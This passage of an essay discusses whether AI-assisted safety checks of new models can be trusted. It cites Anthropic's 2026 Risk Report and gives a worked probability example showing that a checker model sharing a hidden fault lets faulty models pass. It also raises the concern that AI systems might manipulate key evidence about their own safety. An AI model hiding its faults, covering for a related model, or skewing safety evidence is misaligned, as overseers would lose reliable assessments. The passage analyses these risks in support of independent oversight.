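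The question of how to trust a successor has returned in a different form because AI now helps design and check new models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, based partly on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments and direct assessments. It also includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here because Anthropic is collecting evidence rather than seeking a proof. But the evidence is weaker when whoever checks it is less independent.

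Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a hidden fault, and a checker finds 90% of such faults and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance of a fault drops to about 1%. Now suppose that in half of the cases where the model is faulty, the checker has the same fault and can't detect it. The chance after a pass is then almost 6%. If the checker always shares the fault, every model passes and the chance stays at 10%.

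Researchers can't yet measure how often two related models share a fault, so they don't know which of these figures is most accurate. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem in its policy, which recommends that companies at the automated-research threshold consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence about their safety. An outside reviewer or a checker from another company would be more independent, as long as they could examine the model itself rather than rely on summaries that its predecessors helped write.
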